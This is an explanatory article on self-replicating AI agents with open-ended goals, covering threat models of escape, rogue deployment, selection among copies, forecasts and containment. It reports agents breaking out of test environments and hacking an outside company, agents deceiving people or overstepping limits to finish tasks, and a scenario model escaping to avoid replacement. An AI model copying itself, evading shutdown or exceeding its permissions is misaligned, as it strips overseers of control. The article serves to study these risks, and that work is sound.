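# Self-replicating AI agents with open-ended goals: threat models and containment

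## What a self-replicating AI agent is

A self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps and sets up working copies of itself along the way. AI safety researchers worry most about agents with open-ended goals, which are never finished, such as "earn money". Such an agent could acquire computers, run copies of itself on them and keep going after its operator had lost track of it. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, how much damage it would do and whether defenders could remove the copies.

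Self-copying software is much older than language models. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Within a day it had infected some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time (Azhar, 2026, *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*). Morris's worm could only follow the instructions he had written, whereas an AI worm, which uses an AI model to decide how to spread, can in principle read an error message, work out what went wrong and try something else.

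### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a scaffold, which is the software, instructions and memory files around the model. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes out its reasoning, optionally, and then its next action. The scaffold carries out that action, such as running code or opening a web page, and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or something else stops it.

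The model consists of its weights, a file of numbers that training produces. For the largest models, this file is hundreds of gigabytes or more, while a scaffold may take up less space than a photograph. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

Who can stop an agent depends on where its model's weights are. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control. An agent built on one of these models may run on a laptop anywhere, but at every step it sends text to the company and waits for a reply. If the company closes the account, the scaffold remains on the laptop but can do nothing. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. Its maker can take down the download page, but copies already downloaded will keep working, and only someone who controls the machine a copy runs on can stop it.

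A provider also has to notice an agent before it can cut it off. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked a range of models to write a small program that trains a tiny language model to reproduce that same program. Anthropic's content filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, but the same model had already written every such program in the study while working as Hintze's coding assistant. Hintze also gave the task to eighteen smaller models running on local hardware, where no company could block the request. All eighteen failed because they lacked the ability.

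### Four things that go by the name of self-replication

In a headline, "an AI copied itself" can refer to any of four events, which differ in how hard they are to undo.

| What spreads | What each copy needs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, together with a scaffold | A computer powerful enough to run the model | Whoever controls that computer |
| Only the small files that define the agent: its instructions, memory and code | A working account with the company that hosts the model | That company, for all copies at once, or whoever controls the computer |
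| The task, which the agent hands to a different, open-weight model | A computer that can run the stand-in | Whoever controls that computer |
| A piece of text that leads other agents to repeat it | Other people's agents, which read the text in the course of their work | The people who run those agents, or the companies that host their models |

In its fullest sense, self-replication means that an agent copies its own weights. Hintze points out that a language model cannot ordinarily read its own weights, but an agent with access to the disk that holds them can copy the file like any other. This is easy for an agent running on an open-weight model. An agent on a hosted model would first have to steal its weights from the company. The copy is exact, so it has the same abilities and tendencies as the original. Hintze concludes that a population of exact copies will not evolve fitter descendants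 as bacteria do, because Darwinian evolution requires variation. The copies' behaviour can still change, since each keeps its own notes and can revise its plans. Hintze also tried a slower method, training a new model on the output of a small one. This took billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and days of computing, and it passed on only part of the first model's knowledge, so copying the file is the practical method for a large model.

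Copying the agent's own files is far easier, but the resulting copies are more fragile. Each copy has the original's goal and memories and calls the same hosted model, so it works only as long as the provider allows it access.

An agent that installs a different model to take its place is harder to classify. Kinniment and colleagues tested agents running on GPT-4 and Claude, and one of the tasks was to install GPT-J, an older open-weight model, on a rented server. An agent that did this and then passed on its instructions would have reproduced its goal but not its underlying model, and the successor might be much less able. This counts as replication if the concern is whether a harmful project survives, but not if the concern is whether a particular model can escape its developer.

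Self-repeating text works more like a chain letter. An agent that reads the text in an email, document or message may act on it and include the same text in what it sends out. The text spreads without anyone installing anything or moving a model. The agents that pass it on belong to other people and may go back to normal as soon as the text is out of their memory.

### Replication as part of a larger ability

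Copying a file achieves little if the copy shuts down a week later because nobody has paid for the server. The concept that researchers use for the whole package is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. The research organisation METR, then named ARC Evals, proposed it in July 2023, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). The fullest early statement is the December 2023 version of METR's report, by Kinniment and colleagues. A system is capable of ARA, on their definition, to the extent that it can do four things without help:

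- make money, through freelance work or crime, for example;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

A system can meet the definition without being able to steal its own weights or escape from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left these abilities out deliberately, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after the weights were leaked or stolen. Once outsiders have the weights, the model no longer has to escape, and they can retrain it to be better at surviving. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* notes that Anthropic used a variant with more emphasis on attack, which added exploiting security flaws and deceiving people.

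METR became interested in the threshold because it is much harder for a developer to estimate what thousands or millions of copies of a model might do over years than what one copy might do in an afternoon. They could spend their earnings on more copies, better scaffolds and perhaps training a successor. Even crude activities such as blackmail could do serious harm at that scale.

The models of 2023 were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). METR tested four agents on twelve tasks, all chosen to be easier than ARA itself, and the agents completed only the easiest. That result is now outdated, but one design choice still matters for interpreting newer tests. When a model refused a task, the human overseers rewrote the refusal as an agreement and let the run continue, because they were testing whether the agent could do the task, not whether it was inclined to. Tests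 of this kind provide little evidence about how agents behave when nobody edits their answers.

### Kinds of rogue activity

People use "rogue" AI to mean anything from a test that went wrong to a machine uprising. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026) objects to the word as an anthropomorphism that hides the real issues. An interviewee quoted by Fortune (2026) made a similar complaint about incidents involving Anthropic's models, saying the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do." The objection is fair if "rogue" implies malice, but much weaker if it means only that an agent acts outside the control of whoever is responsible for it, whatever its motive.

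*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day, at a worldwide cost that Sourbut puts at trillions of dollars a year, but the damage is still largely manageable because defenders keep finding and fixing weaknesses. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment in which the agent's operators placed it. In a full escape, the agent also keeps running somewhere its developer cannot reach. In insider infiltration, the agent stays where it is and works against the organisation from within.

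By October 2026 the first two had happened, and Sourbut called the other two hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". The running example is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Axios reported in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack during testing. It combined both types because the agents left their test environment and then broke into an outside company.

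Without such distinctions, people cannot agree on how many incidents count as escapes. In August, Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* identified only one incident reported up to then, the one at Hugging Face, as an AI "breaking out". A month later, Techdirt listed three major cases of agents evading containment, including one that Transformer had considered and excluded.

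An agent can break in or break out without copying itself. Replication matters most for full escape, where a single copy on a single machine would be easy to lose, but it can also be part of infiltration. A rogue deployment is an agent running without authorisation on the computers of the company that built or uses it. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* also applies the term to weights that somebody, or the model itself, has taken and run elsewhere. Inside the company, the agent has a great deal of computing power nearby, but the company owns the machines and can inspect them. Outside, the agent has to find its own computers, and nobody can see all of them.

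### Where a dangerous goal comes from

An agent could come to pursue a harmful, lasting goal in three ways. The simplest is that someone gives it one deliberately, as when a criminal sets up an agent to make money by fraud and tells it to spread. The second is carelessness. A trader might tell an agent to make as much money as it can, give it a payment card and stop checking on it, and the agent might then buy computers and start copies of itself because the instruction didn't rule that out. The third is that training leaves the model with a tendency to pursue something its developers did not intend, even if nobody gives the agent that goal.

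*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) mainly distinguishes between misuse, where people intend the harm, and misalignment, where the system pursues something other than what people wanted. The careless trader and the model that acquired its aim in training are both cases of misalignment. They still seem worth separating, because a better instruction would have fixed the trader's problem but would not remove an aim that didn't come from an instruction. The Hugging Face attack looks closest to the trader's case, because OpenAI had asked its models to solve a hacking challenge and they used methods that nobody had approved.

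The origins can also overlap. Grey and Segerie note that misuse can lead to misalignment by corrupting a model's training. Once copies are spreading, the people trying to remove them may be unable to tell how the spread began.

### Why an open-ended goal matters

The trader's agent had no instruction to protect itself or to multiply. The idea that it might do so anyway goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and that these tendencies "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones because the same things are useful for almost any purpose.

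An agent whose goal is to earn money has reason to keep working indefinitely, because earning more always serves the goal better. It also has reason to buy computing power, which lets it do more work per day, and to copy itself, since a second copy doubles the labour and keeps earning if the first one fails. Avoiding shutdown serves the goal too, because the agent earns nothing once someone shuts it down. None of these reasons depends on a fear of death or a wish for power.

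A deadline weakens an agent's incentive to evade shutdown. If there is a probability *p* that somebody shuts the agent down on any given day, an agent with no deadline can expect to run for 1/*p* days. That is 100 days if *p* is 1 percent, and 200 days if the agent finds a way to halve the risk. If its goal expires after 30 days, the expected number of working days is (1 − (1 − *p*)^30)/*p*, or about 26.0 at a daily risk of 1 percent and 27.9 at half a percent. Halving the risk then gains the agent only about 7 percent more working time, which may not justify the effort or the attention it would attract.

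Winning an election is a goal of this second sort. An agent told to help a candidate win has nothing left to do after the vote and no reason to keep copies running. The deadline limits how long the agent runs, but not how hard it tries. Before the vote, more money, accounts and copies may all help, perhaps most in the last weeks. The wording of the goal also matters, because "keep this party in power" concerns elections but has no end date. Some goals give an agent reason to avoid acquiring resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

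Philosophers have questioned how general the instrumental convergence thesis is. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study how a rational agent with randomly picked desires would choose. Gallow found that the agent would favour choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve its present desires, but found no reason to give better than even odds that it would promote its own survival or gather resources. Critics reply that instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later choices, which a model of a single choice cannot represent.

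Much of this dispute can be set aside for agents told to earn money, because that goal was not drawn at random and money is itself a resource. Gallow's finding about chance is also relevant to goals that look safely limited. An agent that must have $500 by Friday, and wants to be as sure of it as possible, may still see a use for a spare copy of itself. None of these arguments can settle whether a given language model will act on such reasons. They describe what a rational agent would do, but a model shaped by human writing and later training may overlook such a reason, or write it down and not act on it.

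## The case that such agents could escape control for good

The case for permanent escape requires only that one agent start copying itself and then find new computers faster than people shut its copies down, even if most models would never act on reasons like these. Many who hold this view compare the result to a pest or a computer virus, which can be stupid and still very hard to get rid of.

### Five steps and what each assumes

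1. An agent gets loose, or somebody releases it. This assumes only that one of the many people running agents is malicious or careless enough. If the agent uses an open-weight model, it doesn't have to escape from a company first.
2. The agent obtains computing power. It can rent machines with money that it earns or that its operator gave it, or it can break into them. This assumes that income or theft covers its costs, and that some sellers do not look closely at who is buying.
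3. It makes working copies. For an agent on a hosted model, this assumes that the provider keeps serving every copy. With an open-weight model, the agent must find hardware powerful enough to run it.
4. Some copies survive removal. Most copies could be easy to find and the step would still hold, as long as defenders miss a few.
5. The survivors multiply again. Each copy must on average set up more than one successor before somebody removes it, and must go on doing so as defenders learn.

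If each step had an 80 percent chance of holding, the whole chain would have a chance of about 33 percent. But there would be many attempts. If a single release had a 1 percent chance of ending in permanent escape, the chance of at least one escape among 500 independent releases would be above 99 percent. That figure depends heavily on the releases being independent. If cloud companies check their customers well enough to stop one agent from renting a server, the same checks would probably stop most of the others, so the 500 releases would be closer to a single attempt.

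### No off switch and no recall

The main reason to expect some copies to survive is that no single owner controls all the machines. When the copies run an open-weight model on scattered machines, each owner is subject to their own country's laws, and someone has to find them all and persuade or compel them to act. This can be hard even with ordinary malware. In 2021 police from eight countries seized servers belonging to Emotet, a criminal malware network, and made arrests. Emotet was spreading again within a year, even though it had no language model to revise its plans.

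Anestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, adds an economic reason. The copies run in the same data centres as ordinary businesses, so governments could remove all of them only by switching off most data centres, which no economy could withstand. Governments instead target the most harmful copies first, and the quieter ones keep running. Owners of machines may also have reasons not to help. In the story, a cloud provider notices unusual purchases and suspects that a highly capable AI is renting its servers. Reporting it would probably mean confiscation without compensation, so the provider, or one of its employees, copies the weights and sells access to them.

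One reasonable objection is that an agent funded by fraud still has to buy computing power. The fraud itself may be hard to stop, but the firms that sell computing power are easier to watch than the world's fraud victims, and a larger operation is easier to notice. Although there is no single off switch, a few dozen companies acting together might be nearly as effective.

Open-weight models make the problem last because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and anyone who has it can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. In Anestrand's scenario, the first model able to replicate over the cloud appears in early 2026, and the first wave of rogue agents comes about six months later, when somebody openly releases a comparable model. If that is right, controlling hosted models would delay rogue agents only until open-weight models catch up.

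A model that nobody can withdraw may still become obsolete. Its abilities stay roughly where they were at release, apart from what retraining and better scaffolds add, while defenders move on to newer models. Similarly, in the scenario, once a stronger model leaks and becomes widely available, it quickly replaces most of the existing rogue population. The permanent threat would therefore come from a continuing supply of new open models, more than from any one of them.

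### How selection would change the copies

The boldest claim is that the copies that spread and hide best will become the most common, whatever goal they started with. Hendrycks (2023) argues for this most fully in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents can differ in their goals and planning ability. They resemble their predecessors because people and agents copy or modify what already exists, and some will spread faster than others.

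Defenders' removals could strongly favor agents that hide well, even if no agent learns anything or wants to survive. Suppose that 99 percent of a population of agents are careless and 1 percent hide well. Both kinds copy themselves equally fast, but defenders remove 10 percent of the careless agents each day and only 5 percent of the hiders. The ratio of hiders to careless agents then grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90 a day, and the two kinds are equally common after 85 days.

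Hendrycks calls the traits that win such contests selfish, meaning they spread the agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Loose constraints are one example. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better over many tasks. He was writing mainly about agents that companies and armies adopt under competitive pressure, but the argument seems to apply more directly to escaped copies, because they have no customers who might prefer well-behaved agents.

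Hintze's point that exact copies cannot evolve only partly weakens this argument. Different people will release agents with different instructions, so the population would vary from the start. Copies that keep their own notes can also rewrite their instructions, and the next copy inherits the changes. Exact copying may even help selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI systems that design their own successors and finds that fitness, meaning success at reproducing, need not rise over time and can even fall to zero, because a successful system may design poor descendants. But fitness climbs to the highest reachable level if it has an upper bound and every system has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. An agent that duplicates its files nearly meets the second condition.

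Attempts to control self-replicating agents can favor the ones that escape. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes a "breeder" setting, where people decide which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" setting, where the open environment decides. It argues that in an ecosystem setting even very simple systems reliably evolve to cheat and deceive. A summary from the researchers' institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research (*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*), adds that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever helps a system escape that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Breeding has made farm animals more docile over thousands of years, but AI developers select for intelligence, which may make their systems harder to control.

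*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) offers a way to work out how imperfect control can be before it fails. Suppose that alignment with human wishes reduces an AI system's offspring by a fraction *c*, and that people remove a fraction *π* of the offspring of any system they judge to be self-directed. If they never misjudge, aligned systems out-reproduce self-directed ones whenever *π* is larger than *c*. If they misjudge a fraction *ε* of cases, a self-directed system loses only (1 − *ε*)*π* of its offspring on average. With *c* at 10 percent and *ε* at 40 percent, the penalty has to exceed 16.7 percent, and it has to be higher still because people will also penalise some aligned systems by mistake. So imperfect control can work against openly self-directed systems. The paper also considers systems that make a display of compliance and systems that escape the penalty,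 and against these a heavier penalty may do little.

Selection changes the mix of a population but not necessarily its size, a limit that its advocates do not always stress. In the calculation above, the hiders take over even if both kinds are dying out, and many lineages in nature have gone extinct. Rewritten instructions also cannot take an agent far beyond what its underlying model can do. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reject Hendrycks's argument as it stands because intelligent people direct the development of AI, which makes it less Darwinian and more like the domestication of animals. This is a good reply about commercial products, but it has less force against copies that nobody is directing. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), which answers a separate commentary, reports that Boudry agrees uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat and mainly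 disputes how close it is.

### Agents that consist of a few text files

In early 2026, the sudden popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, drew attention to agents that could spread by copying only their own small files. A handful of text files, around 50 kilobytes in all, distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another, and anyone can download the rest of the scaffold. Agents that might spread this way are now called personality self-replicators.

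A slow home connection could upload even a megabyte of an agent's notes in about a second, but would need about nine days to upload a large model's weights, which may take up a terabyte. Such agents could therefore start to spread well before any model could steal its own weights. They would also combine features that earlier self-copying things had separately. Computer worms spread easily but cannot change their plans, and chain letters need people to pass them on.

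People who warn about personality self-replicators expect much less harm from them than from escaped weights. They mention scams, spam and wasted computing power, and compare the likely harm to that of computer viruses. They also concede that a hosting company can shut down an agent's server, a model provider can refuse its requests, and banks can block its money. These defences weaken once an agent can switch to a capable open-weight model, and the problem then becomes part of the older worry about models that run their own weights.

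Critics have raised several practical objections:

- Agents that can work for long periods need expensive models, and petty fraud may not bring in enough to pay for them.
- The best hosted models tend to ask permission and to refuse harmful projects, so even a person who set out to build such an agent might fail.
- Websites have long experience of keeping bots from opening accounts.
- Cryptocurrency payments leave a public trail.
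- Clumsy attempts would come before successful ones and would give defenders time to study them.

The objections about cost and refusals are the strongest, but both depend on hosted models staying well ahead of open ones, and the critics who raised them expected that to change within months. The objection about payment trails is weaker than it sounds, because investigators have to know which payments to follow, and an agent's requests may not stand out among the tens of trillions of tokens that model providers handle each day.

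One worry in the discussion was that a half-hearted clean-up could do more harm than none, because it would leave behind the copies that had best withstood it. Some participants thought that a few inept replicators might be useful as a warning. Others thought that most self-copying agents would turn out to be honest traders, because crime is a small part of the economy. In spring 2026, one participant gave a 50 percent chance of seeing personality self-replicators by the end of the year. Another, who had helped raise the alarm, put the chance of serious harm from them in 2026 below 20 percent.

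### A forecast with dates

Most versions of the argument have no dates in them, which makes them hard to check. Anestrand's scenario is an exception. In it the first rogue agents appear in mid-2026. Some people release them carelessly and others deliberately, often with money to get started. By November 2026 about 100,000 are running, with these goals:

| Goal | Share | Number | Activities in the scenario |
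|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 | Legal work and crime, with most of the income spent on more computing power |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | Propaganda, espionage and attacks on infrastructure, with state resources at the start |
| Miscellaneous | 7% | 7,000 | Anything from helping people to spreading a message |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 | Attacks on power grids, water plants and ports, most of which fail |

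The split rests on a modest form of the selection argument. Agents that earn money dominate because their operators give them more to start with and because they can pay for copies. Destructive agents stay rare because defenders concentrate on them, but they never disappear because agents from the other groups keep turning destructive. The total population reaches about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of the year. When a reader asked about larger effects, Anestrand answered that the population could not exceed a few million because models as capable as the ones in the story need too much hardware.

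Events have not followed this timetable. In June 2026 the Rogue AI Agent Tracker (2026), an anonymous website and therefore a weak source, had recorded no copies that lasted in the wild and no agent that had acquired new infrastructure on its own. In July Müller and colleagues, who have every reason to report any outbreak, wrote that "we are still before the catastrophic event". In October, a month before the scenario reaches 100,000 agents, Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical. A few quiet copies could have gone unnoticed, but tens of thousands of agents committing crimes and another 3,000 attacking ports and power grids would have been very hard to miss.

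The forecast seems more accurate so far about what models can do than about how many self-replicating agents there would be. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the machines they ran on. If models can do part of what the scenario requires and no large population has appeared, the obstacle is probably another step, such as paying for computers, surviving attempts at removal, or having enough people who want to release such agents. A delay would not refute the argument, which requires only one success and sets no deadline, but each year without a success should lower confidence that the steps are easy.

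### What is supposed to follow from spread

A population of copies could be permanent without being catastrophic. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Computer viruses have persisted for decades without being either. People who fear permanent escape disagree about how the spread of copies would lead to harm on that scale.

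Müller and colleagues argue that AI systems and people draw on the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system will sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. The system would not have to be especially intelligent, since the rabies virus manipulates the animals it infects without being intelligent. This is the most direct route from spread to disaster, but it assumes that the copies keep multiplying for a very long time. If Anestrand is right that hardware limits the population to a few million, the copies would probably run short of suitable computers before they threatened anybody's food or water.

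In Anestrand's story, spread does the most damage by giving more people access to strong models. A terrorist group uses a small cluster of copies of a leaked model to work on a biological weapon. A pandemic follows in August 2027, and the story doesn't say whether that group or careless research caused it. In October, a far more capable model called Agent-4 learns that its developer plans to replace it, and escapes. Neither the pandemic nor the escape requires a million rogue agents to be at large already. The same reader thought the scenario underrated persuasion and expected agents to work early on building groups of human followers. Anestrand agreed that some might.

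*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a route to catastrophe that does not require an escape. AI systems become embedded in society and expand their influence in ways that people cannot reverse. Companies hand over decisions to them because their competitors do, and each step looks sensible at the time. On this account, a population of rogue agents is one symptom of a wider loss of control, and removing every unauthorised copy would not solve the main problem.

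Müller and colleagues argue for acting before these disagreements are settled. They cite the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is a good argument for measures such as identity checks on large buyers of computing power or plans to stop an outbreak early. It is a weaker argument for their main recommendation, absolute and complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems, because such control would be very expensive and may no longer be possible with open-weight models already on private computers around the world.

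## The case that the danger is small or lies elsewhere

Skeptics of the escape scenario raise different objections. Some think large models are too bulky and expensive to spread like a virus. Others accept that an agent could spread, but expect criminals to do far more harm with agents that stay under their control. Still others worry a great deal about AI systems acting on their own, but think such a system would be most dangerous inside the company that built it.

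### Hardware, traffic and the decline of worms

Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, made an early version of the physical argument. Early internet worms were small programs that could spread widely within hours, but a language model needs specialised processors (GPUs) with a lot of memory, which most computers lack. Rohlf thought that a model might earn enough from honest online work to rent such machines, but not enough to train a better model.

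Rohlf also pointed out that worms were still possible but large outbreaks had become rare. Software became harder to exploit, the internet's machines became more varied, owners installed fixes sooner, and defenders organised to stop outbreaks as they happened. Spies and thieves also came to value security flaws that nobody else knew about, and preferred to use them quietly rather than reveal them by releasing a worm. An AI agent trying to spread would face these obstacles as well as the shortage of GPUs.

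More recent doubts concern the size of model files. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that copying a full model is not like copying a small worm, and thought that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present. The article also reports that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and the two experts the article names work at a consultancy and a business school.

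The experiment that prompted these comments partly supports them. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had models copy themselves between machines the researchers had deliberately left insecure. They wrote that the main bottleneck in the wild would probably be finding servers that are reachable, insecure and equipped with suitable GPUs. Only a small fraction of servers on the internet have such GPUs.

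But the hardware requirement keeps falling. In the same experiment, a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) produced a working copy in 33 percent of the attempts it did not refuse. A previous-generation model with 122 billion parameters did so in 19 percent. The smaller model runs on a single data-centre GPU that rents for one or two dollars an hour, and it is small enough for high-end consumer graphics cards.

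An agent can also install another model in place of its own, as the agents built on Claude and GPT models did in this experiment. Watkins may well be right about Mythos, but an agent running on Mythos could hand its task to a much smaller and less capable model. The hardware limit therefore still restricts which agents could become numerous, even if it does not prevent replication.

How suspicious the traffic looks depends on where the copying happens. The 122-billion-parameter model takes up about 119 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 16 minutes. A transfer that large should stand out at an accounting firm, but it is routine at companies that work with AI, which are also the most likely to have suitable GPUs.

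Air and colleagues note that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. The comparison makes spreading look easier than it is, because the researchers had told the agent where to find its next target. A population that doubled every hour would grow from one copy to a million in 20 hours, but the experiment did not measure how long an agent would need to find each new machine, and that search would probably determine how fast it spread.

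Rohlf considered replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model in 2024 could find and exploit security flaws in real time. That reason no longer holds. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, by September 2026 the company's model Astra, given the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

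Rohlf expected defenders to gain more than attackers from such skills, because defenders could find and fix the flaws themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also says that defenders can have the advantage for now, but describes this period as brief. Worms declined partly because flaws are scarce and attackers save them for quiet use. That could change with agents that can easily find new flaws, since they have less reason to save them.

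### Criminals who use agents

In the experiment by Air and colleagues, the models copied themselves because the researchers told them to. Watkins thought the more immediate danger was criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks, and ranked self-replication as less urgent than ransomware, stolen passwords and attacks through suppliers.

Air and colleagues also see fewer barriers to deliberate release, because a criminal or state-backed group can start with an open-weight model. They add that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests of models from 2023 to 2025. The models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent over that period.

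Most professional criminals would have little use for an agent that multiplies by itself. A fraudster wants to keep the money, not spend it on more servers, and a growing population of copies attracts attention that, on Rohlf's account, attackers have learned to avoid. Criminals might therefore run large numbers of agents as tools and shut them down after each job. AI-assisted crime could then cause very large losses without any agent escaping.

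This does not account for operators who lose control after releasing an agent. They may lose interest, lose the passwords or go to prison. A fraud run by people usually ends when the police arrest them, but an agent that runs on an open-weight model and pays its own bills could continue without its operator. Rohlf, otherwise a sceptic, says "there is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers" and doubts that the prospect of arrest would deter such an agent.

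It then makes little difference to the people who have to remove the copies whether the operator or the agent started the spread. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, defines autonomous replication to cover both cases, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative".

None of this shows that replicating agents would do more harm than ordinary AI-assisted crime, and Watkins's ranking may be correct. For most defenders the ranking hardly matters, because fixing flaws, protecting passwords and watching networks help against both. It matters more to police and governments, who can arrest a ransomware gang but would need a different plan for copies that no longer have an operator.

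### Agents inside AI companies

An agent that works for an AI company can use the company's strongest models as well as its computing power, and it may help write the code that trains and monitors the next model. OpenAI's framework warns that a model that can act for long periods without direction, and can get past isolation and monitoring, could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. A few thousand copies committing fraud on rented servers would not have comparable influence. If this is right, a misaligned agent could do more damage by staying at the company than by escaping.

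METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides the best evidence on how far such an agent could get. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR then assessed whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

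It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more specifically that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

This is partly because the agents' abilities were uneven. They completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents, the skills a hidden deployment would need most. The evidence on motive was also mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that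 had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

These conclusions apply to early 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. The pilot also depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR allowed them to redact it. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by it, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about which omissions mattered.

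METR did not compare agents inside a company with copies outside it, and both sides of that argument can use its findings. An inside agent has more computing power and influence, but it runs on machines that one owner can switch off. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company did something similar after the Hugging Face attack. It paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release.

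Nobody could do the same to copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Monitoring inside a company, however, takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much as the model activity it covers.

An agent inside a company is therefore probably more dangerous while it runs, though a population of agents outside is probably harder to end. An inside agent can also start an outside population, since it is well placed to copy the company's best weights out. But better security inside the companies would do little to stop copies of open-weight models.

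### How companies' safety rules changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are voluntary policies that link dangerous abilities to safeguards. Early versions of both tracked autonomous replication as one such ability, but later versions gave it a much smaller formal role.

| Date | Policy | How it treats autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 | An ability that triggers stricter safeguards |
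| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first version | Part of a tracked risk called "Model Autonomy" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's policy, version 2.0 | A "checkpoint" that does not by itself require those safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's framework, version 2 | A subject for research that no longer holds up a release |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | No longer among the abilities that trigger those safeguards |

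In 2025 OpenAI divided Model Autonomy into parts and kept tracking only self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. It stopped tracking replication because it judged that its threat model (its account of how replication would lead to severe harm) was not yet mature enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's decision only weakly supports the sceptics, because it found the risk poorly understood and did not say it was small.

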